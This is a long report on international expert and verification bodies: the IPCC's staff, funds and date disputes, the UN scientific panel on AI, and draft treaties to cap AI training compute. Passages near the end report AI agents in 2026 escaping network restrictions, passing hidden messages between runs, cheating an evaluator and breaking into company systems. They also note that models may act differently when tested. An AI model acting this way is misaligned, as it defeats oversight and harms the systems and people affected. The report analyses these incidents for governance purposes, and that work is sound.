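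Governments that host a unit share in this knowledge. Hughes counted who spoke at a panel meeting in South Korea in October 2010. Ten countries made 276 of the 433 interventions from the floor. The United States (50) and Switzerland (43) spoke most often, and both were hosting units at the time. Saudi Arabia hosted none but came next with 33, while Germany, the third host, made 24. Countries that care most about the IPCC may be more likely both to pay for a unit and to speak. One meeting is not enough to tell whether hosting or interest in the IPCC explains the pattern, and a count of interventions does not show whose words ended up in a text.

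The secretariat's history is better evidence of where the authority lies. In 2008 its head, Renate Christ, asked for two science officers to help with subjects that cut across the working groups. A task group of the panel refused, replying that the support units provided the IPCC's "in-house scientific expertise" and that the secretariat should stick to administration. Soon afterwards, journalists seized on an error about Himalayan glaciers in the fourth assessment. An outside review blamed the chair and the secretariat for a "sluggish response", although the science officers Christ had requested might have answered faster.

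The support staff have access that nobody else has, but this evidence doesn't establish that they have influence. Hughes describes many points at which staff could affect the wording, but gives no example of a finding they changed.

The schedule also shows the limits of the units' influence. Planning the timetable is one of their main tasks, and the head of Working Group II's unit presented the proposed dates in Hangzhou, but governments have refused to adopt them ever since. The staff lost control of this administrative task once member states decided that the dates were political.

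### A small secretariat and a shrinking fund

The IPCC (2026) reported in March that its secretariat has 17 staff, including one junior officer on a temporary posting. They are formally UN staff, work in WMO's headquarters and answer to the panel. They spend much of their time arranging travel. Between October 2025 and March 2026 they arranged it for 454 participants at author meetings and workshops, and also handled 39 legal agreements.

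Contributions to the IPCC are voluntary. Governments and organisations give to a trust fund, which mostly pays for people from poorer countries to attend meetings. In 2025 the fund received 3.8 million Swiss francs and spent 6.9 million, so its balance fell from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. Spending had already exceeded income in 2024, before the United States withdrew, so the American decision made an existing shortfall worse.

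The IPCC (2026) also calculated what would happen if contributions stayed at the 2025 level:

- **Spending as planned.** The balance would drop below 5 million francs, the sum needed to close down in an orderly way, in the second half of 2027. The fund would be empty by the end of 2028, before the assessment was finished.
- **Most meetings online.** With other cuts too, the fund would last, but only 3.7 million francs would remain at the end of 2029.
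- **All meetings online.** The fund would recover to 12.5 million francs by 2029, but the IPCC would also have to give up scientific editing, translation and printing for the whole seventh assessment.

The sums are small for governments. Contributions of 5.8 million francs a year would pay for the planned work through 2029 and leave the closing reserve intact, so the gap is about 2 million a year. But in June 2026 the deputy secretary said that only 19 percent of that year's approved budget had arrived, according to PINA, a Pacific news service.

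Support units hardly appear in these accounts because their hosts pay for them directly. This gives the IPCC experienced scientists and managers whom its trust fund could not afford, but the host can stop paying, and the help is uneven. Hughes found that a unit mainly serves the co-chair it sits beside, although it is supposed to assist both. China, which has co-chaired Working Group I since the third assessment, built up its own support within its meteorological service, but few developing countries could do the same.

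### The American withdrawal

In January 2025 Working Group III had support staff in Washington, in Asheville, North Carolina, and in Kuala Lumpur. One of its co-chairs, Katherine Calvin, was NASA's chief scientist. Nine of the ten support staff were American, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Trump Blocked Federal Scientists from Attending Latest IPCC Meeting*. The Malaysian office, at the other co-chair's university, also got some of its money from the United States.

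The staff had to stop all IPCC work on 14 February, and NASA ended the contract for the Washington office. A NASA spokesperson cited guidance to cut "non-essential consulting contracts" (Keating, McSweeney and Tandon, 2025, *IPCC report timeline still undecided after ‘most difficult’ meeting in China*). The US government also barred its officials from the Hangzhou meeting later that month, and Calvin did not attend either. The United States had never missed an IPCC meeting before. Jim Skea, the British scientist who chairs the IPCC, said nobody there had mentioned the absence, since about 60 members are absent each time.

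On 7 January 2026, the US president ordered federal agencies to take immediate steps to withdraw from 66 bodies, including the IPCC and the UN climate convention. The memorandum, published in the Federal Register as *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), does not name the WMO or the UN Environment Programme. Any country that belongs to those two can be a member of the IPCC, so a later president could probably send delegates back without a new treaty.

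Other countries slowly replaced the staff. A head of science started work in Germany in May 2025, and a senior scientist in Malaysia that October. The co-chairs created two posts in Luxembourg in August 2025 and were still filling them the following March. By mid-2026 the group's IPCC web page, *Working Group III Mitigation of Climate Change*, listed eight support staff in six countries, two of them still in the United States. Calvin remained co-chair. The IPCC's *Report by the Working Group III* (2026) acknowledges support for the unit from nine governments during this assessment, including Australia, Ireland, Singapore, Sweden and the United States.

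The report itself suffered little visible damage. The group selected 222 authors and review editors, compared with 226 for the previous assessment. More than 70 American scientists are working on the seventh assessment, and 74 worked on the sixth, according to *The IPCC’s turbulent life after Trump*, a Bloomberg newsletter. Most came through a network that the American Geophysical Union, a scientific society, organised after the government withdrew. One scientist told Inside Climate News, in *Some US Scientists Stick with the IPCC Despite the Administration Pulling Out*, that he would pay his own way if he had to.

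So a host government could disrupt a support unit for a year or more without stopping the report. But this disruption was fairly easy to absorb because, when the contract ended, Working Group III had no authors or draft and already had a second office in Malaysia. If a host withdrew a few weeks before the approval session, the working group would lose the people who knew where every number in the summary came from, and new staff could not learn that in time.

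Money proved harder to replace than people. Keating and colleagues calculate that the United States has provided about 30 percent of voluntary contributions since 1988, more than 53 million francs and over four times as much as the next direct contributor. When the first Trump administration cut its payments in 2017, other countries gave more, but this time total contributions kept falling. In spring 2026, Inside Climate News reported in *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch* that the fund had lost about 30 percent of its value in recent years because of the American withdrawal and uneven support from others. Skea said in the article that he had no "existential angst" about it.

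### The dispute over dates

By December Skea was calling the situation "existential", but the immediate danger was disagreement over timing rather than a lack of money. Governments had failed six times since January 2024 to agree when the three main reports should appear. Most of the countries that want them early hope to use them in the Paris Agreement's second global stocktake, a review of progress on climate change that ends in late 2028. India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia are among the most vocal supporters of publishing the reports on impacts and mitigation later, according to Carbon Brief's October 2026 *Q&A* on the failed talks in Addis Ababa. They say scientists in developing countries need more time to produce research and governments need more time to review drafts.

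*Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (Bomzan, 2026) lists four proposed timetables for the panel's reports. The fastest would deliver Working Group III's report in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. The technical phase of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so even on the fastest schedule only the physical science report would be out by then. The other two reports could still reach ministers before the final conference.

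The budget became part of this quarrel because paying for an author meeting in a given year implies a schedule. Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate and IPCC author, explained in Carbon Brief's December 2026 *Q&A* that without an agreed budget, the secretariat is not allowed to spend money it already has, whether on author meetings or on its own routine work. A few governments could therefore have halted much of the IPCC even though it still had millions of francs.

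Early on 4 December, after three days of online talks, governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027 and put off the dates again. More than 30 African countries had warned that poor connections and time differences would make it hard to take part, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten managed to. Moving meetings online is also the IPCC's main way of saving money, so the cheapest plan for continuing the assessment would exclude some of the countries that the trust fund is meant to bring in.

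The seventh assessment has no publication dates because the governments that still attend the panel's meetings disagree. The United States did not start this deadlock, which began a year before it withdrew, but its absence has made money tighter.

### Whether approval weakens the science

Governments can delay a report and change what its summary says. Some scholars doubt that a body with this much government involvement can give independent scientific advice.

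The seventh assessment has no approved summary yet, but Skea said the Hangzhou talks on the outlines "had some of the quality of an approval session". Saudi Arabia and India objected to singling out "tipping points" in a chapter title, while Switzerland and others wanted to keep the words. The final title refers to "critical thresholds, including tipping points", which keeps the subject in the report but makes the phrase less prominent.

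A second dispute was over plain-language summaries, which experts had suggested adding for readers such as local officials. About 20 countries supported a milder version, in which authors would give an overview of each chapter. Algeria, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia opposed it. They would have lost a vote at the OPCW, but the IPCC works by consensus, so the panel dropped the idea.

Governments made the best-known changes to a summary in April 2014, when they met in Berlin to approve Working Group III's part of the fifth assessment. They removed figures showing emissions by country income group. Robert Stavins, an economist who helped lead the chapter on international co-operation, complained in an open letter that they had also cut about three quarters of the summary's text on that subject. The figures and the chapter remained in the full report.

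These cases are notorious, so they are weak evidence of how often governments damage a summary, but they do suggest which material is most at risk. Delegates fought over text that might imply which countries should cut emissions or pay for the cuts. A statement about how much the planet has warmed assigns no such duty, and a government that wanted to delete it would have to argue with the authors in front of everyone else. Approval therefore probably distorts the summaries on mitigation more than those on physical science. Readers can compare a summary with the chapters to see what governments took out, but few ministers will do this.

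In return, a government that has approved an IPCC summary line by line finds it much harder to dismiss the contents as other countries' opinion. The chemical weapons investigators never had this advantage. Russia could reject their findings on Syria because it had opposed their mandate and lost the vote. Hughes describes the IPCC's reports as the accepted knowledge base for the UN climate negotiations. This is technical authority in the sense used here, because the governments that accept the findings include major oil producers with reason to dislike them. The size of the benefit is uncertain, because nobody can observe how these governments would have treated the same summary if scientists had issued it alone.

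Governments do not take part equally in that approval. The Hangzhou meeting ran more than 30 hours over, and many delegates from small islands and the poorest countries had to leave before the final decisions. Large delegations can wait, which gives them an advantage in a negotiation that ends when people are exhausted. The trust fund pays for some delegates' travel but cannot give a country a larger delegation.

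If the United States stays away when governments approve the seventh assessment's summaries, it will have no chance to weaken them. But it also will not have accepted them, so its officials will be able to dismiss the findings without contradicting colleagues who agreed to every line.

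## The UN scientific panel on AI: independence in its first year

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI summarizes research for governments, much as the IPCC does, but no government approves its text. Forty experts write it with help from a small group of UN staff. They first met in March 2026 and published a preliminary report in July. In September they added a brief on AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) that had got around their restrictions at OpenAI. The Panel has no inspectors and cannot require companies or governments to give it information.

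### What the founding text grants and omits

The UN General Assembly set out the Panel's mandate in the four-page *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which member states adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The mandate excludes military AI. The Panel's forty experts serve for three years in a personal capacity. They must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and may add thematic briefs when they see fit. They present the report at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a new yearly meeting of governments and other groups.

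The experts choose the subjects of their briefs, which gives them a partial right of initiative, but they cannot open an inquiry that anyone is required to answer.

The resolution sets up no plenary of governments like the IPCC's. The Panel's co-chairs appear before the General Assembly up to twice a year to hear member states' views, but nobody votes on the findings. The resolution also contains no rules of procedure. It does not specify how the experts should settle a disagreement, who reviews their drafts, when a member should stay out of a discussion, or whether anyone can remove a member. The Chemical Weapons Convention also had no provision for removing the head of its secretariat, but member states voted José Bustani out of that post in 2002.

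In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke traces these gaps to a split in the negotiations, where he represented a bloc of 134 developing countries. His bloc wanted a loose link through which governments could guide the Panel's administration and governance, and a larger part in nominating the experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. The negotiators could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text and left the Panel's leaders to work out the rules. Almost everyone agreed that the Panel should be independent of large technology companies.

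The IPCC's experience supports arguments both for and against government involvement, which makes its summaries hard for governments to disown but has also left its next reports without publication dates. The Panel published its first report less than four months after its first meeting.

### How the UN chose the forty members

More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call for members in the autumn of 2025. The Philippine news outlet Inquirer reported that three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET). The Secretary-General, António Guterres, then recommended forty candidates for the forty seats, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The resolution allows no more than two members of the same nationality or affiliation and no UN employees.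 The United States and China each have two nationals on the Panel.

At the first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected two co-chairs: Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The United States objected to the appointments. An American official said the administration would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained of "the nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members. The first objection fits the Panel poorly because the Panel has no authority over anyone. The second has some basis. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel lists criteria such as expertise, gender and geographical balance, which are too general to explain why the UN chose these forty people over the other 2,560 candidates.

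### Where the secretariat sits and what it does

Oweke writes that member states were unwilling to give the secretariat's work to ODET, which promotes digital cooperation and advises the UN's leaders on AI. But *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes the secretariat as part of ODET.

The two accounts are compatible, because Oweke describes what states wanted and Tucker and colleagues describe what the UN then did. In the resolution, states named no host and asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" from across the UN system, "within existing resources". In practice, ODET and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinate the work, as the UN's FAQ confirms. ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* presents the Panel as part of the office's science work. Other agencies lend staff, which preserves some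 of what the states asked for.

In its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people under the heading of its secretariat.

| Role | Employer | People |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | ODET | 1 |
| Coordination and support | ODET | 3 |
| Fundraising and logistics | ODET | 2 |
| Communications | ODET | 3 |
| Editing and drafting | United Nations University | 3 |
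| Rapporteurs | UNESCO (3), ITU (2), the UN human rights office (2), the UN Industrial Development Organization (1), the UN Department of Peace Operations (1) | 9 |

The list does not show how much of their time these people spend on the Panel, so the secretariat may be much smaller than 21 full-time posts.

According to Oweke, governments meant the UN to provide only administration and logistics. The resolution sets no such limit, since its word "appropriate" could cover almost anything. The United Nations says the staff also give "other substantive support as requested by the Panel", and 12 of the 21 staff have job titles that suggest they work on the text.

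The UN has partly separated the office from the scientific work. The three drafters answer to the Panel on content and language and to their university on administrative matters, but they must follow the secretariat's timetable and share what they produce with it, so ODET can presumably see drafts. The UN also says that the secretariat does not direct the scientific work and that the Panel's findings need no UN approval. These assurances are helpful, but they appear in a list of frequently asked questions, not in the resolution.

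Tucker and colleagues want a clear firewall because ODET has its own policy mandate. A few passages in the July report show why this might matter. The Panel called a UN-based platform for talks among AI developers, governments and scientists "one promising option", and wrote that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries. UN officials would welcome both. But the experts may well have reached these views on their own, and without a record of who drafted which sentence, the passages are not evidence of staff influence.

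Gill also claimed too much for the report. In a United Nations press release, he said that its findings on inequality were "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside". The Panel had summarized existing research and verified nothing itself. Robert Floyd's promise about the test ban network was a similar overstatement, although the Panel had no comparable network.

### A first report in under four months

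The experts met in person once, for three days in Madrid, and held more than 60 meetings online. Their report covers seven areas, from the science of AI to child safety. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page, the report's central warning is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The experts also describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that wait for firm evidence may get it too late to act.

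An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, and outside experts review its drafts. The Panel described its report as a foundation for wider consultation with outside experts, so much of their review was to come after publication. The report shows small signs of haste, such as duplicate entries in its reference list for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and for a paper on chatbots that flatter their users.

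Tucker and colleagues had a more serious complaint about how the Panel reported disagreement. The Panel says that its job includes documenting where scientists disagree, yet it presented the text as a "broad consensus" that no member was "expected to endorse" in every detail. The report shows conflicting evidence in places. For example, it contrasts a 15 percent relative fall in employment among young American workers in exposed jobs with Danish data that show almost no effect. But readers cannot tell where the forty members themselves disagreed, or how many must agree before a sentence is included. The critics asked the Panel to publish its method for reaching conclusions, along with meeting summaries and minority views, all of which it can do without anyone's permission.

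### Donors without amounts

The General Assembly gave the Panel no budget of its own. It told the UN to use existing resources and invited governments, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions "that are made public in the interest of full transparency". The July report names four donors: Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which eBay's founder set up. The secretariat thanked them for money and help in kind, and said the Panel could not have done its work without them.

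Tucker and colleagues found no information on the size of donors' contributions, any conditions attached, or the split between money and other help. The amounts matter because the Panel would be fairly safe if one of four equal donors withdrew, but could close if it lost a donor that paid for nearly everything. The IPCC publishes its trust fund's income and spending, so outsiders can judge how exposed it is to a donor's withdrawal.

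Germany, Japan and Spain are home to few leading AI developers. By the Panel's figures, institutions in the United States and China produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025. The three governments therefore have less obvious reason to protect a particular company than the American or Chinese government would. The critics object that the Panel warns about the exclusion of poorer countries while depending on three rich ones and a fund built on technology wealth. They recommend pooled contributions, so that no donor's money pays for a particular output. Pooling would address earmarking but not the Panel's general dependence on a few donors.

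### Members' interests

Oweke counts four members whose main job is at a large American technology company. His count leaves out companies elsewhere, smaller firms, research grants and shareholdings, so it is a minimum for commercial ties. Some members also have ties to governments. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members* page, Yutaka Matsuo of the University of Tokyo chairs an expert committee on AI strategy under Japan's Cabinet Office. Japan is one of the donors.

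Such ties are hard to avoid because much of the expertise is in the companies. Under the resolution, candidates had to declare all financial, professional and personal interests that might affect their impartiality, and those appointed must keep their declarations up to date. But the resolution doesn't require the UN to publish the declarations, and doesn't specify who should examine them or what should happen if there is a conflict of interest.

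In July, Tucker and colleagues found no published declarations of interest. They noted that the European Medicines Agency puts individual forms in a searchable database, while the IPCC keeps its forms confidential but has a standing committee to review them. They favour publication, a standing committee and rules on when members must withdraw from a discussion. Dignum disclosed in the same article that she had sat on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, and the editors added that their site, Tech Policy Press, had received funding from Omidyar.

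The issue came up again on 25 September, four days after the Panel published its brief on OpenAI. In *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*, an investigation for the British news site Byline Times, Ahmed (2026) reported that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed the leading AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged "conflicts" of interest.

That acknowledgement is hard to reconcile with the UN's standing position that disclosure and personal service help to keep the advice impartial. The Panel had defended itself in July, saying that it had "exercised full discretion" over the report's content and that each member had promised to take no instructions from any government or other source. That promise does not cover a member who is lenient towards a company, perhaps without noticing, because the company's backers also fund the member's research.

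Failure to disclose an interest publicly is a fault in the Panel's procedures, whatever its reports say. Showing that the interest altered a finding requires further evidence, such as a draft that changed after a donor saw it, a condition in a grant, or a member's objection to an edit. Tucker and colleagues wrote that the gaps they had found were "not evidence of capture". A tie to a company's funders is not evidence of an altered finding either, even when the UN admits that the tie is a conflict of interest.

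The text of the September brief does not by itself show whether the Panel favoured OpenAI. In its press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI said the immediate lesson was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked". It also said that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. A panel that wanted to please OpenAI's backers is unlikely to have chosen this subject, but some readers thought the brief was too lenient on the company.

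Interests can also be intellectual. Tucker and colleagues observed that the July report gives most prominence to the most advanced models and catastrophic risk, which match the research agendas of some of the Panel's best-known members. They wanted an explanation of how the Panel had ranked its topics, not because they doubted those members' integrity, but because a declaration of shareholdings would not reveal this sort of influence.

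### Evidence that the companies control

Even a panel with no conflicts of interest would have to rely on AI companies for much of its evidence, as the Panel itself says. Companies largely design the safety tests for their own models, and government experts mostly see the results that developers choose to share. Without independent testing of the kind that drugs and aircraft undergo, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

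For this point the Panel cites the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an earlier assessment that Bengio also chaired. Their agreement is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if different people had led them.

The test results have other faults. A model may have memorised the answers from its training data, or it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. It may also score so high that the test can't distinguish it from a better model. Some checks require access to a model's internal workings, which outsiders get only if the company agrees.

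Tucker and colleagues argue that the Panel acknowledges this weakness but relies on the same evidence without explaining how it corrects for it. According to the July report, for instance, top scores on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19 percent in January 2025 to 88 percent in 2026. The report also cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that AI can complete doubled every four to seven months. The criticism of the Panel's method is fair, because the Panel could have marked which figures came from developers. It is less convincing as a reason to doubt the trend, because these figures come from the research groups Epoch AI and METR, which are not developers, and several tests show the same trend.

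The IPCC also relies on other people's research, but thousands of scientists can measure temperature without the cooperation of oil companies. Only the developer can test an AI model it has not released. The Panel has no evidence of its own comparable to the samples that nuclear inspectors took themselves in North Korea.

The first brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, shows how much the panel can do without such access. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, passed messages between runs that should have been separate, and cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No human directed the individual steps. According to the summary on its web page, the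 brief draws on disclosures by both companies, an investigation by METR and wider research.

The Panel published within about two months of the events, much faster than the IPCC could have. This was possible because the companies had disclosed the incident and METR had already investigated it. If OpenAI had kept quiet, the Panel would have had no power to find out. Its briefs will therefore tend to cover companies that disclose their failures, which may not be the companies with the worst failures.

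Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, criticized the brief on different grounds. They argued that the agents had behaved as expected for a system with a fixed goal and weak limits, and that the Panel had treated a company's careless engineering as a mysterious property of the model. They objected to wording that attributes motives to agents, such as a passage on agents who "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to help the group. In their view, existing liability law gives enough reason to act.

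This criticism is partly mistaken. The Panel did identify poor cybersecurity, and it could not have recommended liability because its mandate forbids it to prescribe policy. The criticism of emphasis is stronger, because a panel that learns about an accident from the company's own account may also adopt the company's description of it. An investigator who could interview engineers and read internal messages could better judge whether managers had ignored warnings. Several proposals for AI inspectorates would give inspectors that kind of access.

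### The review in 2027

The Panel can publish without any government's permission, which gives it considerable autonomy, but its technical authority is unproven. The first Global Dialogue, in Geneva in July, drew representatives of 163 countries, according to ODET. Their attendance shows interest, but not that a government would accept a finding it disliked. The harder test will come when the Panel criticises a company that a powerful government wants to protect. The United States had distanced itself before the Panel had any findings.

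Governments also keep some control over the Panel's future. The resolution allows the General Assembly to decide, in a review at the session that opens in September 2027, whether the Panel's terms of reference continue, even though the UN calls it a "standing" body. The members' terms run until early 2029, so the Assembly could change or end the Panel's mandate while they are still serving. Their next annual report is due a few months before that session, for the second Global Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

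## Proposed international bodies to verify limits on AI

As of December 2026, no treaty body inspects AI developers. The UN's scientific panel on AI depends on what companies choose to disclose, and no company has to open a data centre to an international inspector. Researchers have been proposing agencies with stronger powers since at least 2023. Two AI companies have let in outside evaluators, largely on their own terms, and the European Commission has had the legal power to examine AI models since August 2026.

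### From a compute cap to a superintelligence treaty

Most proposals limit computing power, or "compute", because training the most advanced ("frontier") models takes thousands of specialised chips. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, proposed banning any AI system that needs more than an agreed amount. His treaty leaves the agency that would enforce the cap to later negotiations, which governments that dislike inspections could prolong.

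*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) described an International AI Agency that would grow in stages, starting with national AI safety institutes jointly testing frontier models and ending with monitoring and trial inspections of data centres. Like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), it would both spread the technology's benefits and check for misuse. A separate agreement would stop exports of advanced chips to any country whose AI regulation the agency had not certified.

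Robert Trager and colleagues had proposed certification a year earlier, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023). Their agency would certify countries rather than companies, checking whether each government regulates its AI developers to an agreed standard, much as the UN's civil aviation agency audits national regulators. Members would refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and restrict chip exports to those countries.

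Certification needs fewer inspectors, and they would not have to handle a company's models, but it depends on national regulators being honest about their own industries. The hardest cases would be the United States and China, which have most of the leading developers. An agency might well refuse a certificate to a small country, but refusing one to the United States would oblige every other member to restrict trade with it.

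The most detailed drafts come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Two of its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. The treaty text published with the book proposes an International Superintelligence Agency with a conference, a council and a technical secretariat, the same three organs as the weapons inspectorates.

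A second MIRI draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), omits the conference. It proposes a coalition with only two organs, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body, and sets out the institutional rules in Article III. The draft has fifteen articles, according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), which compares the first, a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, to Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

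### Who would control the Coalition Technical Body

The Council approves "challenge inspections", which are visits prompted by a suspected violation. At first its only members are the United States and China, and both must agree to every "proactive" decision. Approving an inspection presumably counts as proactive, in which case each country could block inspections of its own data centres. By contrast, under the chemical weapons treaty, which Scher and colleagues cite as their model for these inspections, a challenge inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's own council vote to stop it.

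Routine checks are much stricter. Before a medium-sized training run can start, inspectors "representing the U.S. and the PRC" must be at the site and approve it in writing, and either can refuse. The rule applies in every member country, so a laboratory in Canada would need permission from an American and a Chinese official. These inspectors would act for their governments, as the borrowed UN inspectors in Iraq were suspected of doing. Scher and colleagues chose this arrangement because they expect neither power to trust a third party's word, and they cite the Cold War missile treaties, under which each side checked the other.

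The technical body has a Director-General and seven divisions. The Director-General can disband divisions or create new ones. Article III has no clause on who recruits the staff, how long they serve or whether governments may lend them. It also lacks the usual ban on staff taking instructions from governments.

Only Council members pay into the regular budget, on a scale they set. The budget needs consensus, so either of the first two members could block it alone and leave the agency without a budget. At the nuclear inspectorate, blocking the budget takes more than a third of the Board's votes. Article III also sets no penalty for members that fall behind on payments.

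The Council appoints the Director-General for four years, renewable once, and "can recall" them. The clause doesn't mention grounds for recall or a hearing. José Bustani lacked the same protections when he was dismissed from the OPCW. But both Council members would have to agree to a recall, so a Director-General who had angered only Washington would be safer than Bustani was, at least until the end of the first term, when Washington could block a second.

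**What the staff can do alone.** The technical body can order a developer to pause a training run that shows worrying behaviour. In an emergency, the Director-General can change the compute limits, the size at which a chip cluster needs monitoring, and the boundaries of banned research. These changes last thirty days unless the Council extends them. Staff at the weapons inspectorates can interpret rules but not write new ones.

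However, each Council member can veto any decision of the technical body. So the staff would have great power over companies and smaller countries but almost none over the two countries that matter most. The two-member Council is closer to the UN Security Council than to the nuclear agency's Board of Governors, which Scher and colleagues say it "emulates." That Board is much larger, and none of its members has a veto.

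Scher and colleagues leave several definitions to unwritten annexes, including what counts as an AI chip and how to monitor a training run. Article III also contains a drafting error. It omits Article VIII, on banned research, from the list of articles under which the Director-General may propose technical changes, but the next line allows emergency changes to the boundaries of that research. After the long argument over the word "all" in nuclear agreements, a government that opposed such a change would probably point to the omission.

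Taiwan is a further difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips, but many governments do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest copying its nuclear arrangement, in which Taiwan accepts international inspections under a three-way agreement with the IAEA and the United States.

### What inspectors could count

AI chips are in some ways easier to track than uranium. Belfield found that each type of equipment on the main nuclear export control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Training frontier models also requires large buildings and a lot of electricity, and only five to ten companies do it.

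Scher and colleagues build their limits on this. They measure training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs.

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| Further training of older models, above 10²³ | Banned |

Members would have 120 days to move every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips into declared sites, and would then update a register of chips every 90 days. Sixteen of these chips cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the 16-chip limit by calculating how long a violator would need. At half their theoretical speed, 16 chips take about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years for 10²⁴, so a banned run on undeclared chips would be slow.

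Like chemical weapons inspection, this part of the job involves declared stocks, notice of transfers and witnessed destruction. It is weakest at finding small sites. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 chips, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100.

Inspectors would also have to find out what the chips are doing. Belfield describes one method in which an auditor would send cryptographic puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not respond in time may be busy with an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, so the company's secrets stay safe. But this method cannot show whether a declared run is producing something dangerous.

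AI models are dangerous because of their capabilities, which no instrument measures directly. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities but concede that nobody can confidently predict what a model will do before it is trained. Compute is a proxy for capability that gets worse over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed falls by a factor of three each year.

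At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today will take 10²⁴ ÷ 3ᵗ after *t* years, or 10²² after about 4.2 years. A run that the treaty bans on its first day would by then fall below the level that needs approval, and 16 undeclared chips could finish it in a week. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own.

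The draft addresses this by letting the technical body lower the limits and by requiring members to ban research that would make training more efficient. Inspectors would verify the ban by interviewing researchers, encouraging whistleblowers and checking that approved runs use only methods on an official list. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Verifying the ban is still much harder than counting chips, since a researcher can have a useful idea without equipment an inspector could find.

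### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

Critics objected to the comparison almost as soon as people made it. Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, argued in 2023 that the nuclear governance model won't work for AI. The best argument for their view is probably that AI improves so quickly that inspectors would have to keep changing what they count. Nuclear inspectors can keep the same accounts for decades because a kilogram of plutonium will be as useful to a bomb-maker in ten years as it is today.

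Belfield accepts part of this. His argument depends on progress continuing to require ever more compute, and he writes that large algorithmic improvements, or training spread over many sites, would make his proposals "much less motivating". Huge data centres have remained necessary since 2024, but AI now helps find better methods, so the threefold estimate may be too low.

A finished model is also a file, so copying it leaves the original in place, whereas diverted nuclear material is missing from somewhere. Scher and colleagues accept that governments cannot stop people from using powerful models that developers have already released for download, and their draft tries only to prevent large modifications to them.

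Weapons inspectors mostly learned their trade in government laboratories, which gives governments influence over them, whereas people who understand how frontier AI models are trained mostly learned it at the companies that an agency would inspect. Those companies can pay far more than a UN salary scale. A seven-year limit on staff tenure, like the OPCW's, would send many inspectors back to them.

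Private donors may be able to help fund salaries. The evaluation nonprofit METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. That is more than half of the OPCW's annual budget, although METR's donors may be paying over several years. This shows that an independent body can attract substantial funding for this work, but donors need not renew their gifts.

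These problems don't rule out inspecting data centres, but they suggest that the comparison with nuclear inspection is strongest for chips and weakest for research, where the drafts depend most on successful inspection.

### What the companies let outsiders see

Until recently, evaluators mostly tested a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research, which studies AI deception, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such testing could not have caught the episode in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, because the behaviour arose much earlier in development. It adds that a model can do harm inside a company before release, and that safety depends on the company's procedures as well as the model. In September 2026, after the incident, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators access similar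 to that of employees.

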